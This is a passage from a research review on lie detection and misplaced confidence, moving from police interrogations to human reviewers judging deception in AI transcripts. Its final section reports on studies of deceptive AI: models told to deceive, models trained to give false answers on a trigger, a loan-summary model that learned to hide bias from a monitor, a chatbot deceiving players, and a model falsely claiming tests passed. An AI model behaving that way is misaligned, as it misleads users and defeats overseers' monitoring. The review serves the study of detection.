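### Where misplaced confidence may come from

#### Precise and fluent stories

The students were more confident in calling an item true when it was precise and unlikely to divide opinion, and in calling it false when it was highly divisive. A separate group of 55 people had rated the items for precision and divisiveness. True and false items didn't differ significantly on either rating, so neither quality helped much in telling them apart. The students did well on precise true items and badly on precise false ones, but precision made them more confident in both cases.

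A reader of transcripts could make the same mistake with a smooth, specific account. Detail is a somewhat better cue for detecting lies than precision was for judging these news items, but a liar can exploit readers' trust in it by preparing a detailed story. Sounding confident can also win trust, and Curci and colleagues cite research showing that a witness's apparent confidence strongly affects jurors.

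How easily an answer comes may affect confidence in a similar way. In the news experiment, students were less confident when they took longer to answer, but their slower answers weren't reliably more or less accurate. With the synthetic photographs, people were right 72% of the time in their fastest fifth of responses and 61% in their slowest fifth. Someone who felt sure because an answer came quickly would have been partly justified with the photographs but not with the news items, and couldn't have told the two cases apart from the feeling alone.

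#### Agreement with a stereotype

Judges may also feel sure because a sender fits their idea of a liar, for instance by seeming incompetent. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* found that judges tend to give cues too much weight. If they base their confidence on the same cues, they will be overconfident even when they have chosen sensible cues.

Several cues can also have the same cause. A nervous but honest person might hesitate, contradict themselves and leave out details. A judge who counts these as three separate signs of lying will become much surer than the evidence allows. Bond and DePaulo's finding that some people seem dishonest even when they tell the truth suggests that many judges could confidently accuse the same honest person for the same mistaken reason.

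The reasons that help judges may not be the ones that make them feel sure. In Curci and colleagues' study, judges explained the basis for each verdict. When watching liars, judges who more often mentioned emotional features, such as nervousness or a mismatch between story and feeling, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.30) but less confident (−0.33). When watching truth tellers, judges who more often mentioned the story's consistency, detail or vividness were also more accurate (0.43), but hardly more confident (0.14). The researchers calculated many such correlations with only 50 judges, so some of these may be flukes.

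#### Personal habits

Some people are more confident than others. In the same experiment, judges' average confidence about liars correlated at 0.71 with their average confidence about truth tellers, so judges who were more confident about one group were usually more confident about the other. DePaulo and colleagues found that men were more confident than women, and Guigon and colleagues found the same when people judged news.

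Differences like these can hide a real relationship between confidence and accuracy when researchers pool everyone's verdicts. Suppose one judge's ratings run from 4 to 6, another's from 7 to 9, and each judge is slightly more accurate at the top of their own range. A 6 from the first judge may then deserve more trust than a 7 from the second. Anyone using confidence ratings should compare each judge's verdicts with one another before comparing them with other judges' verdicts.

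Familiarity with the sender can raise confidence too. DePaulo and colleagues found that judges with a closer relationship to the sender felt more confident about both truths and lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who had seen the sender before were three or four percentage points more accurate, so a little extra confidence may be justified. But knowing someone well could easily make a judge much more confident than that.

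#### Little feedback

People rarely find out whether they judged a statement correctly. When they do discover a lie, they often discover it long afterwards, and by then they may not remember how sure they were.

The feedback people do get is also lopsided. When they believe a lie, they often never find out, so the mistake still feels like a correct verdict. When they wrongly doubt someone honest, that person may have no way to prove it. But confessions and exposed lies are memorable, and anyone who was suspicious can count them as successes. Over the years, someone could become more confident without becoming more accurate. This could plausibly explain misplaced confidence, but the confidence studies described here didn't test it.

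Misplaced confidence can also keep people from getting the feedback they need. In the news experiment, students could ask to receive a fact-checking article about each item after the session, and they asked less often when they were more confident. The odds of asking were about six times as high at the lowest confidence as at the highest for items they had judged false, and about two and a half times as high for items they had judged true. Because confidence barely tracked accuracy, the students passed up articles about many items they had got wrong.

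## Are interrogators and other professionals more accurate, or only more confident?

People whose work involves catching liars are usually no better at it than students, but police investigators are more confident. The main evidence that professionals can be better comes from officers who judged real suspects and from interviewers who could ask their own questions.

### The pooled results

In 2006, Aamodt and Custer combined 108 studies covering 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens. Accuracy was also not significantly related to experience or confidence. Bond and DePaulo's analysis probably includes many of the same experiments, so the two analyses aren't independent evidence.

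Vrij (2004), in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve*, notes that professionals tend to think they detect lies better than laypeople do. In the laboratory studies Vrij reviewed, professionals were right 55% of the time on average.

Aamodt and Custer warn that the experiments may not have properly tested how well professionals detect deception. Outside the laboratory, people often judge whether a story makes sense, whether the speaker is answering the question, and whether the answers fit what the speaker or others have said. Most experiments give judges little chance to do this. Professionals could therefore be better than students at detecting deception on the job and still score the same in a laboratory.

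### What the Reid technique teaches

Much of the research on police confidence concerns the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in the United States. John E. Reid developed it with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of investigators have taken the training, including an estimated two-thirds of American police executives.

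The technique starts with an interview to decide whether the suspect is lying. The investigator asks ordinary questions about the case and others meant to provoke revealing reactions, such as whether the suspect knows who committed the crime. Investigators are trained to treat slouching, looking away and unwillingness to name a possible culprit as signs of guilt.

If the investigator decides the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows. The investigator declares the suspect guilty, rejects any denials and presents incriminating evidence, which may be false. The investigator may also suggest excuses that make the crime seem less serious. Eventually the investigator offers the suspect a choice between two incriminating versions of the crime, such as a cold-blooded killing or an accident. Once the suspect admits to something, the investigator tries to turn the admission into a full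 confession.

An innocent person can therefore face a highly coercive interrogation because an investigator misread an interview. The main evidence that the interview works is a 1994 field study of 60 real suspects. Investigators were right 86% of the time, leaving out inconclusive cases, but the researchers had incontrovertible evidence of guilt or innocence in only two of the 60. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, calls the results "simply unreliable" for that reason. When Vrij and colleagues tested the interview in a laboratory, liars were less likely than truth tellers to cross their legs or shift in their seats, the opposite of what the training predicts.

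### Training and experience

In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong tested whether learning such cues helps. They used the mock crimes described earlier. The 16 suspects were questioned on video, and all had an incentive to deny any crime. Forty observers then watched the interrogations, some after training in the cues.

The observers generally couldn't tell true denials from false ones. Trained observers were less accurate than untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts. With so few observers and suspects, it is hard to be sure that training reduces accuracy. But the researchers decided who was trained, so the extra confidence probably came from the training rather than from the kind of person who signs up for it.

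Because a short course might not teach what detectives learn from years of practice, Meissner and Kassin showed the interrogations to 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 trained students and 20 untrained students. Each participant watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime. The researchers told the investigators that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying, which gave them no reason to assume that nearly all were. The investigators were no more accurate than the students, but they were more confident.

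They were also more inclined to call suspects deceptive. They may have distrusted what people told them, or they may have presumed the suspects were guilty. Either should lead them to disbelieve denials, since a guilty suspect who denies the crime is lying. But distrust should also make them doubt confessions, while a presumption of guilt should make them believe confessions.

### True and false confessions

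For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) paid male inmates of a Massachusetts prison to give two taped confessions, one to the crime they were imprisoned for and one to a crime they hadn't committed. For the false confession, each inmate got a one- or two-sentence description of the previous inmate's crime and a couple of minutes to prepare. They chose ten confessions, each from a different inmate, five true and five false.

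The judges were 61 students and 57 investigators with an average of 11 years in law enforcement. Some watched the confessions on video and others only heard them. After each confession, they decided whether the inmate was guilty of the crime and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

| Judges | Medium | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Right overall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
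| Students | Audio | 70.0% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 6.25 |
| Students | Video | 55.9% | 50.3% | 53.4% | 6.18 |
| Investigators | Audio | 69.7% | 60.7% | 54.5% | 7.06 |
| Investigators | Video | 57.9% | 73.6% | 42.1% | 7.65 |

Overall, students were right 58.8% of the time and investigators 48.3%. Both groups believed about 63% of the true confessions, but investigators believed 67% of the false ones and students only 46%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 for the students and slightly below zero for the investigators. So the investigators presumed guilt rather than simply distrusting people.

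Investigators were less accurate than students but more confident, with an average confidence rating of 7.35 on a 1-to-10 scale, compared with 6.21 for students. Kassin and colleagues call the investigators overconfident, but ratings on this scale can't establish that.

Across all 118 judges, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of −0.23. Most of this probably comes from the difference between the two groups. The investigators were more confident and less accurate than the students, which would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.16. Within each group, confidence was probably almost unrelated to accuracy, as in most research on confidence.

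The investigators' poor score is also based on only five false confessions. If one or two of those inmates were unusually convincing to someone with police training, another set of confessions could have produced a smaller gap or none.

#### Was it the base rate?

Investigators might have done badly because half of the confessions were false, presumably a much larger share than they see at work. On the job, an investigator who believed nearly every confession would usually be right.

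To test this, the researchers showed the videos to 20 other investigators and 21 other students, and told them that half the confessions were true. The investigators believed 51.5% of the confessions, down from 65.4% in the first experiment. Their accuracy was 48.5%, higher than the 42.1% for investigators who watched the videos in the first experiment, but still no better than guessing. Students were right 53.8% of the time, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant with so few judges. The investigators were still much more confident than the students, at 7.03 compared with 5.74.

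One sentence of instructions therefore removed the investigators' presumption of guilt, but they still couldn't tell true confessions from false ones and kept most of their extra confidence.

#### The same task with transcripts

None of these experiments used transcripts. *I'd know a false confession if I saw one* (Honts, Kassin and Craig, 2013) used them, but its judges were students rather than police. The researchers collected true and false confessions from 20 young men aged 17 or 18 in juvenile facilities in Idaho, and 259 students each read eight of the confessions.

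The students were right 48.9% of the time. They believed 56.5% of the true confessions and 58.8% of the false ones. Their average confidence was 4.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it was unrelated to accuracy (correlation of −0.01). As in other lie-detection research, they were more confident when they believed a confession than when they doubted it.

The readers may have missed a useful clue in the length of the confessions. Across all 40 interviews, the young men averaged 441 words in their true confessions and 304 in their false ones. If the word counts roughly follow normal curves, someone who believed only the confessions longer than about 370 words would have been right about 65% of the time. The difference may have been smaller in the 16 confessions that the students read, though, and length is a much weaker cue in most research.

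Another 142 students watched or heard eight confessions from the same collection and were right 56.8% of the time. Honts and colleagues conclude that audio and video gave better results than transcripts, but this comparison is weak because the second group attended a different university and judged a different set of confessions. Either difference could explain the gap.

The closest evidence on experts reading transcripts comes from the 62 interviews described earlier, on which expert judges scored nearly five points higher than lay judges. This is too little evidence to show whether the police results would hold for people who only read transcripts.

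### Officers judging real suspects

In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull showed 99 police officers videotapes of real interviews in which suspects in crimes including murder, rape and arson told both truths and lies. This avoided using college students who lie for an experiment, who are poor substitutes for murder suspects. The officers were right 65% of the time, ten percentage points above the average for professionals in laboratory studies, even though they didn't belong to any group already known for detecting lies well.

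Officers who considered themselves experienced in interviewing suspects tended to be more accurate, as did those who said they relied on the suspect's story. Officers who mentioned gaze aversion and fidgeting tended to be less accurate. This fits the laboratory evidence against the Reid cues and suggests that experience can help if officers learn to listen to the suspect's story.

Kassin and colleagues object that the study had no comparison group of laypeople, so the suspects might have been easier to judge than most laboratory liars. Students might also have been right 65% of the time. The researchers didn't vary the stakes, so it isn't clear that high stakes made the lies easier to detect. The officers judged separate statements, whereas an investigator usually has to decide whether a suspect is guilty.

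*Police officers' beliefs about, and use of, cues to deception*, a study of 69 officers, says there is consistent evidence that police can detect high-stakes lies. That seems too strong. In an earlier study of high-stakes lies, police officers watched press conferences at which people asked for help finding relatives they had killed, and the officers did no better than chance.

Even with the real suspects, the officers' confidence had no significant correlation with their accuracy. This is more informative than the same result from a typical laboratory study, because the officers were accurate enough for confidence to be useful. If they favoured neither "truth" nor "lie", 65% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77. An ideal judge at that level would be right about 73% of the time in the more confident half of verdicts and 57% in the other half. But if the correlation compared officers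 with one another, it can't show whether each officer was more accurate when more confident. The officers' confidence also varied with how Mann and colleagues measured it and whether the suspect was lying.

### Exceptional lie detectors

A group average could hide a few officers with real talent, as O'Sullivan and Ekman argue. In 1991, Ekman and O'Sullivan reported that Secret Service agents were right 64% of the time, more than any other group of professionals they tested. Students who listened to confessions in Kassin and colleagues' experiment scored about the same. The tests were different, so the two groups may not be equally skilled, but scoring 64% on one test does not by itself show unusual expertise.

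Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal made a statistical objection to the claim that rare individuals do far better than that. Retesting the people who got high scores on a short test won't necessarily remove everyone who was merely lucky. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 54% chance of being right about any statement:

- About 200 of them would get at least nine out of ten right on a first test.
- About 18 of those would get at least eight out of ten right on a second test.
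- One or two would do so again on a third.

Someone who passed all three tests would look like an expert, but would have no more ability than everyone else.

By the same arithmetic, if 30 people passed all three tests instead of one or two, luck would be a poor explanation, and the result would be evidence of exceptional ability. The number who pass means little without knowing how many people took the tests and how many dropped out. The best check is to give those who passed a long new test, with statements from unfamiliar senders, and count every result.

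Ekman has claimed that people trained in his system, which includes watching for very brief facial expressions, can detect lies with more than 95% accuracy. Vrij's 2015 chapter points out that Ekman had never published data showing this. The system would be of little use with transcripts anyway, because they don't show facial expressions.

### Questioning and evidence

Interrogators can also argue that their job differs from watching a tape. They choose the questions, follow up on strange answers and usually know something about the case.

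Taking part in the conversation doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. According to research that Kassin and colleagues cite, observers judge honesty at least as accurately as participants do. The interviewer's questions may matter more. Vrij's 2015 chapter recommends asking questions the suspect hasn't prepared for, making the interview mentally harder, and holding back evidence until the suspect has committed to a story. Holding back evidence worked in the briefcase experiment described earlier because the guilty suspects' denials contradicted the fingerprints.

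The strongest results come from Levine, whose laboratory staged the trivia game in which players could cheat. He and his colleagues let experienced interviewers question the players, and in nearly every case the interviewers correctly identified who had cheated. Students who watched recordings of these interviews also did far better than the usual 54%.

The students' success suggests that the interviewers' skill lay largely in getting people to say revealing things, which anyone could then notice. If so, a transcript of a well-conducted interview could be much easier to judge than most laboratory transcripts. But the interviewers knew exactly what the players might have done and had only one kind of misconduct to ask about, advantages that a detective often lacks. A good interviewer may also get a cheater to confess, which is useful but isn't the same as recognizing a false denial.

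Outside evidence can also help a great deal, as long as the investigator judges it independently of their first impression. In research by psychologist Steve Charman, described by FIU News (2018), police officers who believed more strongly in a suspect's guilt saw later, ambiguous evidence as more incriminating, an effect Charman calls a "bias snowball".

Misreading neutral evidence can quickly make an officer overconfident. Suppose an officer thinks the odds of guilt are three to one, or 75%. The officer then sees two pieces of evidence, each equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so the odds should stay the same. If the officer treats each piece as three times as likely if the suspect is guilty, the odds rise to 27 to one, or 96%.

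The same thing can happen to someone who trusts the wrong person. In 2009, an informant named al-Balawi killed seven CIA agents and a Jordanian intelligence officer in a suicide attack on a base in Afghanistan. The CIA knew he had posted extreme anti-American views online, but according to Vrij's 2015 chapter, it decided the posts were part of a good cover and let him into the base without a strip search.

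### Why confidence can grow without accuracy

Interrogation gives investigators a kind of feedback, but it is badly suited to teaching them whether they can detect lies. Suppose an investigator interviews 200 suspects, half of them guilty, and can't tell the guilty from the innocent at all. The investigator decides that 100 are lying, 50 of them guilty and 50 innocent, and interrogates them. If 60% of the guilty suspects and 10% of the innocent ones confess, the results look like this:

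| | Guilty | Innocent | What the investigator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogated and confessed | 30 | 5 | 35 apparent successes |
| Interrogated but didn't confess | 20 | 45 | 65 suspects who may have held out |
| Not interrogated | 50 | 50 | Usually nothing more |

The investigator now has 35 confessions that seem to confirm the original judgement, and almost no clear proof of a mistake. Most of the confessions are true, but they are not evidence of skill, because an investigator who chose suspects by tossing a coin would have got the same number.

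False confessions sometimes come to light, but often very late. Five teenagers confessed to the 1989 rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park, and courts cleared them 13 years later, after the real attacker confessed and DNA confirmed his account. According to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, 13% of the more than 3,600 people in the American National Registry of Exonerations had confessed. An investigator may count such a case as a success for years before the truth emerges.

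A trial doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In 60 cases of proven or probable false confessions, juries or judges convicted 73% of the defendants who went to trial. Each conviction would have looked to the investigator like further confirmation. The rate for all false confessions could be different, because these were cases that researchers already knew about.

Investigators can come to see their own suspicion as evidence. Kassin reports that some, when asked about the danger to innocent people, reply that they don't interrogate innocent people. Kassin (2006) describes a military trial in which a man had confessed to rape after five agents interrogated him. There was no independent evidence against him. When asked why they had pressed him so hard, one investigator cited the man's body language and his reactions to their questions.

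This account of misplaced confidence is plausible, but one result counts against it. If investigators grew more confident with every apparent success, those with longer careers should be surer of their verdicts. Among the 57 investigators who judged the inmates' confessions, years of experience barely correlated with confidence (0.04). The more experienced investigators were less accurate (−0.26) and believed more of the false confessions (0.37). With so few people, the study could have missed a modest link between experience and confidence. The extra confidence may instead come early, from training or from being given the job of catching liars, or confident people may be more likely to join the police.

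Kassin and Fong's experiment suggests that training explains at least part of interrogators' greater confidence, because their observers became more confident after learning a list of cues, without questioning any suspects or hearing any confessions. The trained observers could also give more reasons for their verdicts, even though they were wrong more often than untrained observers.

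## How well do reviewers of AI transcripts judge deception, and how sure are they?

A reviewer is someone who judges whether an AI model's transcript is honest or deceptive. Direct evidence is scarce, but it suggests that people judging from words alone detect deception by AI models about as poorly as deception by humans. In the closest experiment, reported in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots, one of which was allowed to deceive them. The visitors identified the deceiver 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

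How well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy is still unknown, because none of the studies described here measured it on AI transcripts with verified ground truth. One obstacle is that ground truth is much harder to establish for an AI model than for a student whom an experimenter has told to lie.

### What an AI transcript contains

Every AI transcript contains the dialogue between the user and the model. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text they produce while working towards an answer, and users may never see it. If the model can run code, send emails or use other tools, the transcript usually records those actions and their results.

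A reviewer can check some of a model's claims against the record of its actions, which is evidence that judges in lie-detection experiments almost never have. If a model tells a user that its program passed every test, the reviewer can check whether the model ran the tests and what happened. The fingerprints in the briefcase experiment served the same purpose. But the record only helps with claims about things it covers, so it can't confirm a model's account of why it recommended one product over another.

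The reasoning trace can be even more revealing, and sometimes a reviewer needs no skill at detecting lies to recognize the deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was instructed to answer incorrectly and asked for a blog post claiming that birds are government surveillance devices. The model wrote in its trace that this was obviously false, then produced an enthusiastic article with invented statistics.

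A trace doesn't necessarily reveal what produced an answer, though, and people are poor at working this out from the text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with traces that two models wrote while solving simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and neither education nor experience with AI helped.

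One problem was about a man running sprints, and the later sentence gave the length of each sprint. That sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that contained the numbers.

These traces did not involve deception, and deleting a filler sentence may change only the order in which a model mentions things. A reviewer looking for an explicit plan to mislead someone has an easier task. The result is more worrying for a reviewer who concludes from a trace that the model gave certain advice for a certain reason, because that is a claim about cause. The result also means that a plan to deceive in the trace is much stronger evidence of deception than an innocent-looking trace is of honesty.

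### How researchers establish ground truth

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and the others, all at Google DeepMind, are mainly interested in strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a statement this way, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Researchers have four main ways of getting at this, and each leaves something open:

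| Method | What the researcher knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to deceive | The instruction | Whether a particular statement is deceptive, and whether playing a part counts |
| Train the model to hide something or answer falsely | What the training rewarded | Whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or only reacting to a trigger |
| Compare the statement with the model's answers elsewhere | That the model contradicted itself | Which answer it believes, if either |
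| Compare the statement with logged actions | That the statement is false | Whether the model made an honest mistake |

#### Telling the model to deceive

Models told to deceive don't always do so. Asad and colleagues told three models to give incorrect answers to ethical dilemmas, and their automated monitor classified between 64% and 100% of the responses as deceptive, depending on the model and the wording. The models sometimes refused, said openly that the answer was wrong, or argued for it as an ethical position.

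Some responses are hard to classify even with the trace. In one dilemma, a doctor can operate on either a famous cancer researcher or a convicted criminal, and the right answer is to choose whoever needs surgery more urgently. A model that was told to give a wrong answer chose the researcher. It wrote in its trace about presenting this answer "while pretending it's correct", which sounds deceptive, but the monitor classified the response as an openly argued ethical view. A reviewer could reasonably choose either label, and neither could be proved wrong.

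Smith and colleagues also object that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to mislead anyone. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to detect models that deceive for their own ends. It matters less for measuring how well people judge transcripts, because most senders in human lie-detection experiments are also following instructions, and the judge still has to distinguish a misleading statement from an honest one. But a model that deceives for its own reasons might write quite differently from one playing a part, so reviewers' accuracy could differ too.

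#### Training the model to deceive

Researchers can also train a model to answer falsely whenever a trigger appears, such as a particular name, so they know exactly when the false answers should occur. But the model might be reacting automatically, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through the bluff. To tell these apart in a model, Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation, including what the model has reason to believe, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

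One example is a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. A reviewer who calls such a summary deceptive is right if the word covers anything that systematically misleads, but may be wrong if it requires intent.

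#### Comparing answers

A third method is to ask the model the same question in a neutral setting. If it answers correctly there but not in the original conversation, it presumably knew the correct answer both times. However, a prompt can change what the model believes, in which case the model is honest in both conversations even though its answers conflict.

Asad and colleagues showed models their own earlier answers, without the original instructions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On questions from a benchmark called MASK, Qwen3-32B gave the answers that a monitor had labeled deceptive an average of 16%, and its other answers 77%. One would expect this if the model knew its deceptive answers were false.

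The results were very different for two models trained to answer falsely whenever the user's message contained a female name. They answered correctly without the name, but with it they gave false answers, which they rated on average 84% and 87% likely to be correct. This contradiction doesn't show whether the models were lying or had two sets of beliefs.

#### Checking the log

Logged actions can prove that a statement is false, which is enough for some purposes. Someone relying on a model's report that the tests passed needs to know if they failed, whatever the model intended. Calling the report deceptive also requires evidence that the model meant to mislead, because it might have misread the output or lost track of which version it tested. If the log shows the failure just before the model reported success, an innocent mistake is less likely but still possible.

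A log also can't expose deception that uses only true statements. A model might run ten experiments and report only the two that worked. Its report could be accurate but still misleading, like Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend in the first section.

#### Labels taken from the trace

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by labelling responses according to what the model wrote in its trace. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but doubt that it always will be. But if reviewers in a study read the same trace, their scores mostly measure whether they interpreted it as the researchers did. To test whether reviewers can detect deception, researchers need labels based on something the reviewers can't see, such as a hidden instruction.

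### Agreement is not accuracy

When researchers lack ground truth, they often compare one judge's labels with another's. High agreement can help show that an automated monitor could stand in for human readers, but it doesn't show that either labels transcripts correctly.

Asad and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify responses as deceptive or not. They compared its labels with those of 22 student annotators, who read the prompt, the response and the reasoning trace. The monitor had an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses. F1 combines two figures:

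- Precision: people had labelled 94.4% of the responses that the monitor called deceptive as deceptive too.
- Recall: the monitor caught 88.9% of the responses that people had labelled deceptive.

The monitor in Asad and colleagues' study had an F1 of 0.916, but its accuracy, measured as agreement with the human annotators, was about 89%. Their figures imply that the annotators labelled about 69% of the responses deceptive, so a monitor that called everything deceptive would have had an F1 of 0.81. Two judges labelling the same shares of responses deceptive at random would have agreed on about 55%, so the monitor clearly reproduced much of the annotators' judgement.

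The 89% agreement between the monitor and the annotators doesn't show how often the annotators were right. If the two were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, each would be right about 94% of the time. But if they tended to make the same mistakes, each could be right little more than half the time and they would still agree this often. Shared mistakes are plausible, because both read the same trace and could have misread it in the same way. Asad and colleagues say that agreement isn't accuracy here, since these responses have no ground-truth labels for deception. The datasets do include correct answers, but a model can give a wrong answer without trying to deceive.

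The annotators and the monitor also had different definitions of deception. The annotators were instructed to label a response deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, and not to infer intent. The monitor was instructed to look for evidence that the model was deliberately misleading someone. The annotators and the monitor usually gave the same label anyway, possibly because many responses were obvious cases under either definition.

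Other models agreed with the monitor less often. Asad and colleagues gave three of them the same instructions and 600 responses, and the models agreed with the monitor 70%, 80% and 82% of the time. People had labelled a different sample, so these figures don't show that the monitor agrees more with people than with other models. But a reviewer's apparent accuracy could easily change by several points depending on which model supplied the "right" answers.

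#### People as the standard

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, used human judgement to choose between measures of deception. They had language models play roles such as a seller persuading a buyer to visit a house. Twenty annotators rated 60 of the dialogues from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive), and the researchers compared these ratings with five automated measures.

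Belief misalignment, a measure the researchers designed, matched the human ratings best. A language model estimates what the listener believes about each fact, such as whether the house has a garage, before and after the conversation. The measure is how much further from the truth those beliefs are afterward. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.79, compared with only 0.58 for a language model that directly rated how deceptive each statement was.

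With 60 dialogues, some of the ranking may be due to chance. The second-best measure had a correlation of 0.74, and if each dialogue counted once, the margin of error on either figure is about 0.1. A high correlation also isn't evidence that people noticed the deception. If people overlook a seller's subtle omission, a measure that fails to detect it will match their judgments better than one that does.

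Belief misalignment doesn't measure intent either. A seller model that described a nonexistent garage because it misread its instructions would mislead the buyer just as much as one that lied.

Abdulhai and colleagues knew the true facts about each house, so they could have tested whether annotators recognized false claims, but the correlations don't show whether they did. The paper's estimate that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns matches the average of a language model's yes-or-no verdicts on individual statements, so its accuracy depends on how accurate those verdicts are.

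#### When most readers agree on the wrong answer

Levy and colleagues knew the right answers in their experiment on maths traces, so they could check whether participants who agreed were also accurate. On questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. Individual answers were right 29% of the time, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy, but treating the most popular choice as ground truth on those questions would still have given the wrong answer about 60% of the time.

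### Questioning a deceptive chatbot

Candussio and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the roles themselves. Each player read a short case file, such as one about an offensive email sent from a festival's account, and then questioned two agents, both running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers instructed one agent to tell the truth and allowed the other to deceive. They told both agents that the player would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty. The player could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's conversation.

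Over three days, players finished 415 games and chose correctly in 235 of them, or 56.6%. If the games were independent, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so players probably did slightly better than guessing. But visitors shared a computer and could play again, so the true margin may be wider.

It's tempting to compare this with the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for human liars and conclude that AI models are easier to catch. But the tasks are different. Most judges of human liars see one statement and call it honest or deceptive, while these players compared two agents and knew that exactly one was the deceiver. A comparison is easier. For two options,

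share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a percentage. A score of 56.6% gives a d′ of about 0.24, the same as the average for human liars. Someone with that d′ who had to judge one agent alone would be right only about 55% of the time. The match is partly luck, because the margin of error on the players' d′ runs from about 0.07 to 0.41, but the experiment gives no sign that AI deception was easier to spot.

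The forced choice also hides truth bias, because a player couldn't call both agents honest, as a trusting reviewer might. The result shows how well players could tell the agents apart, but not how often they would have suspected an agent if nobody had told them one was deceptive.

#### What the labels mean

The ground truth in this experiment is the agent's role, not whether each statement was true. The deceptive agent could choose to lie or tell the truth, so a player might have read several honest answers from it. Some of the truthful agents also had something to hide, which could make them seem evasive. In a case about stolen bank passwords, for example, the truthful agent had suffered an embarrassing shutdown and would discuss it only under pressure.

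Players were right 59.9% of the time in the email case, 55.4% in the bank case and 46.7% in a case where the deceptive agent impersonated a superhero. These differences could be due to chance.

#### Why questioning didn't help more

Players asked both agents much the same questions in nearly two thirds of the games, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. Players who asked about specific facts, such as access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Both gaps could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a player who makes an accusation may have already decided who is guilty, and that the accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly.

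The interviewers in Levine's cheating experiment, by contrast, did extremely well by asking good questions. They were experienced and were asking about something that had really happened. The festival players were untrained and could ask at most eight questions. They also had no evidence to hold back, since both agents knew the basic facts.

#### The clues that players missed

The two agents did write differently. The deceptive one gave slightly shorter answers (71 words on average, compared with 75). It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and it asked the player questions about three times as often. A simple statistical model that combined these features identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time.

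Candussio and colleagues' main finding is the 19-point gap between players and the statistical model, which shows that the text contained clues players didn't use. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the statistical model had learned from more than 300 games with known answers, while a player couldn't have known beforehand that this chatbot tended to dodge by asking questions. The researchers also tested the statistical model on the same three cases and the same chatbot it had learned from, so it may have learned how GPT-4.1 responds to those three prompts and could be much less accurate with another chatbot.

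The 75.6% also comes from a choice between two agents. It corresponds to a d′ of about 1, or 69% accuracy when judging one agent at a time. That is close to what trained coders and software achieve with human statements.

#### Few other human baselines

Two studies of social deduction games, in which some players secretly work against the rest, don't show how well people detect deceptive models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses the game Mafia, but its human baseline consists of games between people, and a language model tries to identify the mafia members. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies AI agents playing Among Us and leaves mixed groups of humans and AI agents to future work.

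### How sure are reviewers?

Asad and colleagues asked their annotators to rate their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Without ground truth, these ratings can show whether confident annotators agreed more with the monitor or with each other, but not whether confident labels were more often right. Even with ground truth, ratings on this scale could measure resolution but not overconfidence.

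The festival experiment had ground truth, but players only chose an agent and did not rate their confidence. They could stop asking questions whenever they liked, and about 60% stopped before using all eight. If they stopped because they felt sure, and if that feeling was informative, they should have been right more often than players who used all eight. They were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for those who used every question. This is weak evidence about confidence, since players may also have stopped out of boredom or because someone was waiting for the computer.

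Asking players for a confidence rating probably wouldn't have shown whether confidence tracks accuracy either. Even if each player's confidence had perfectly followed the strength of their impression, with a d′ of 0.24 the more confident half of the choices would have been right about 60% of the time and the other half about 53%. An experiment with 415 choices would detect a gap that size only a little more than a third of the time.

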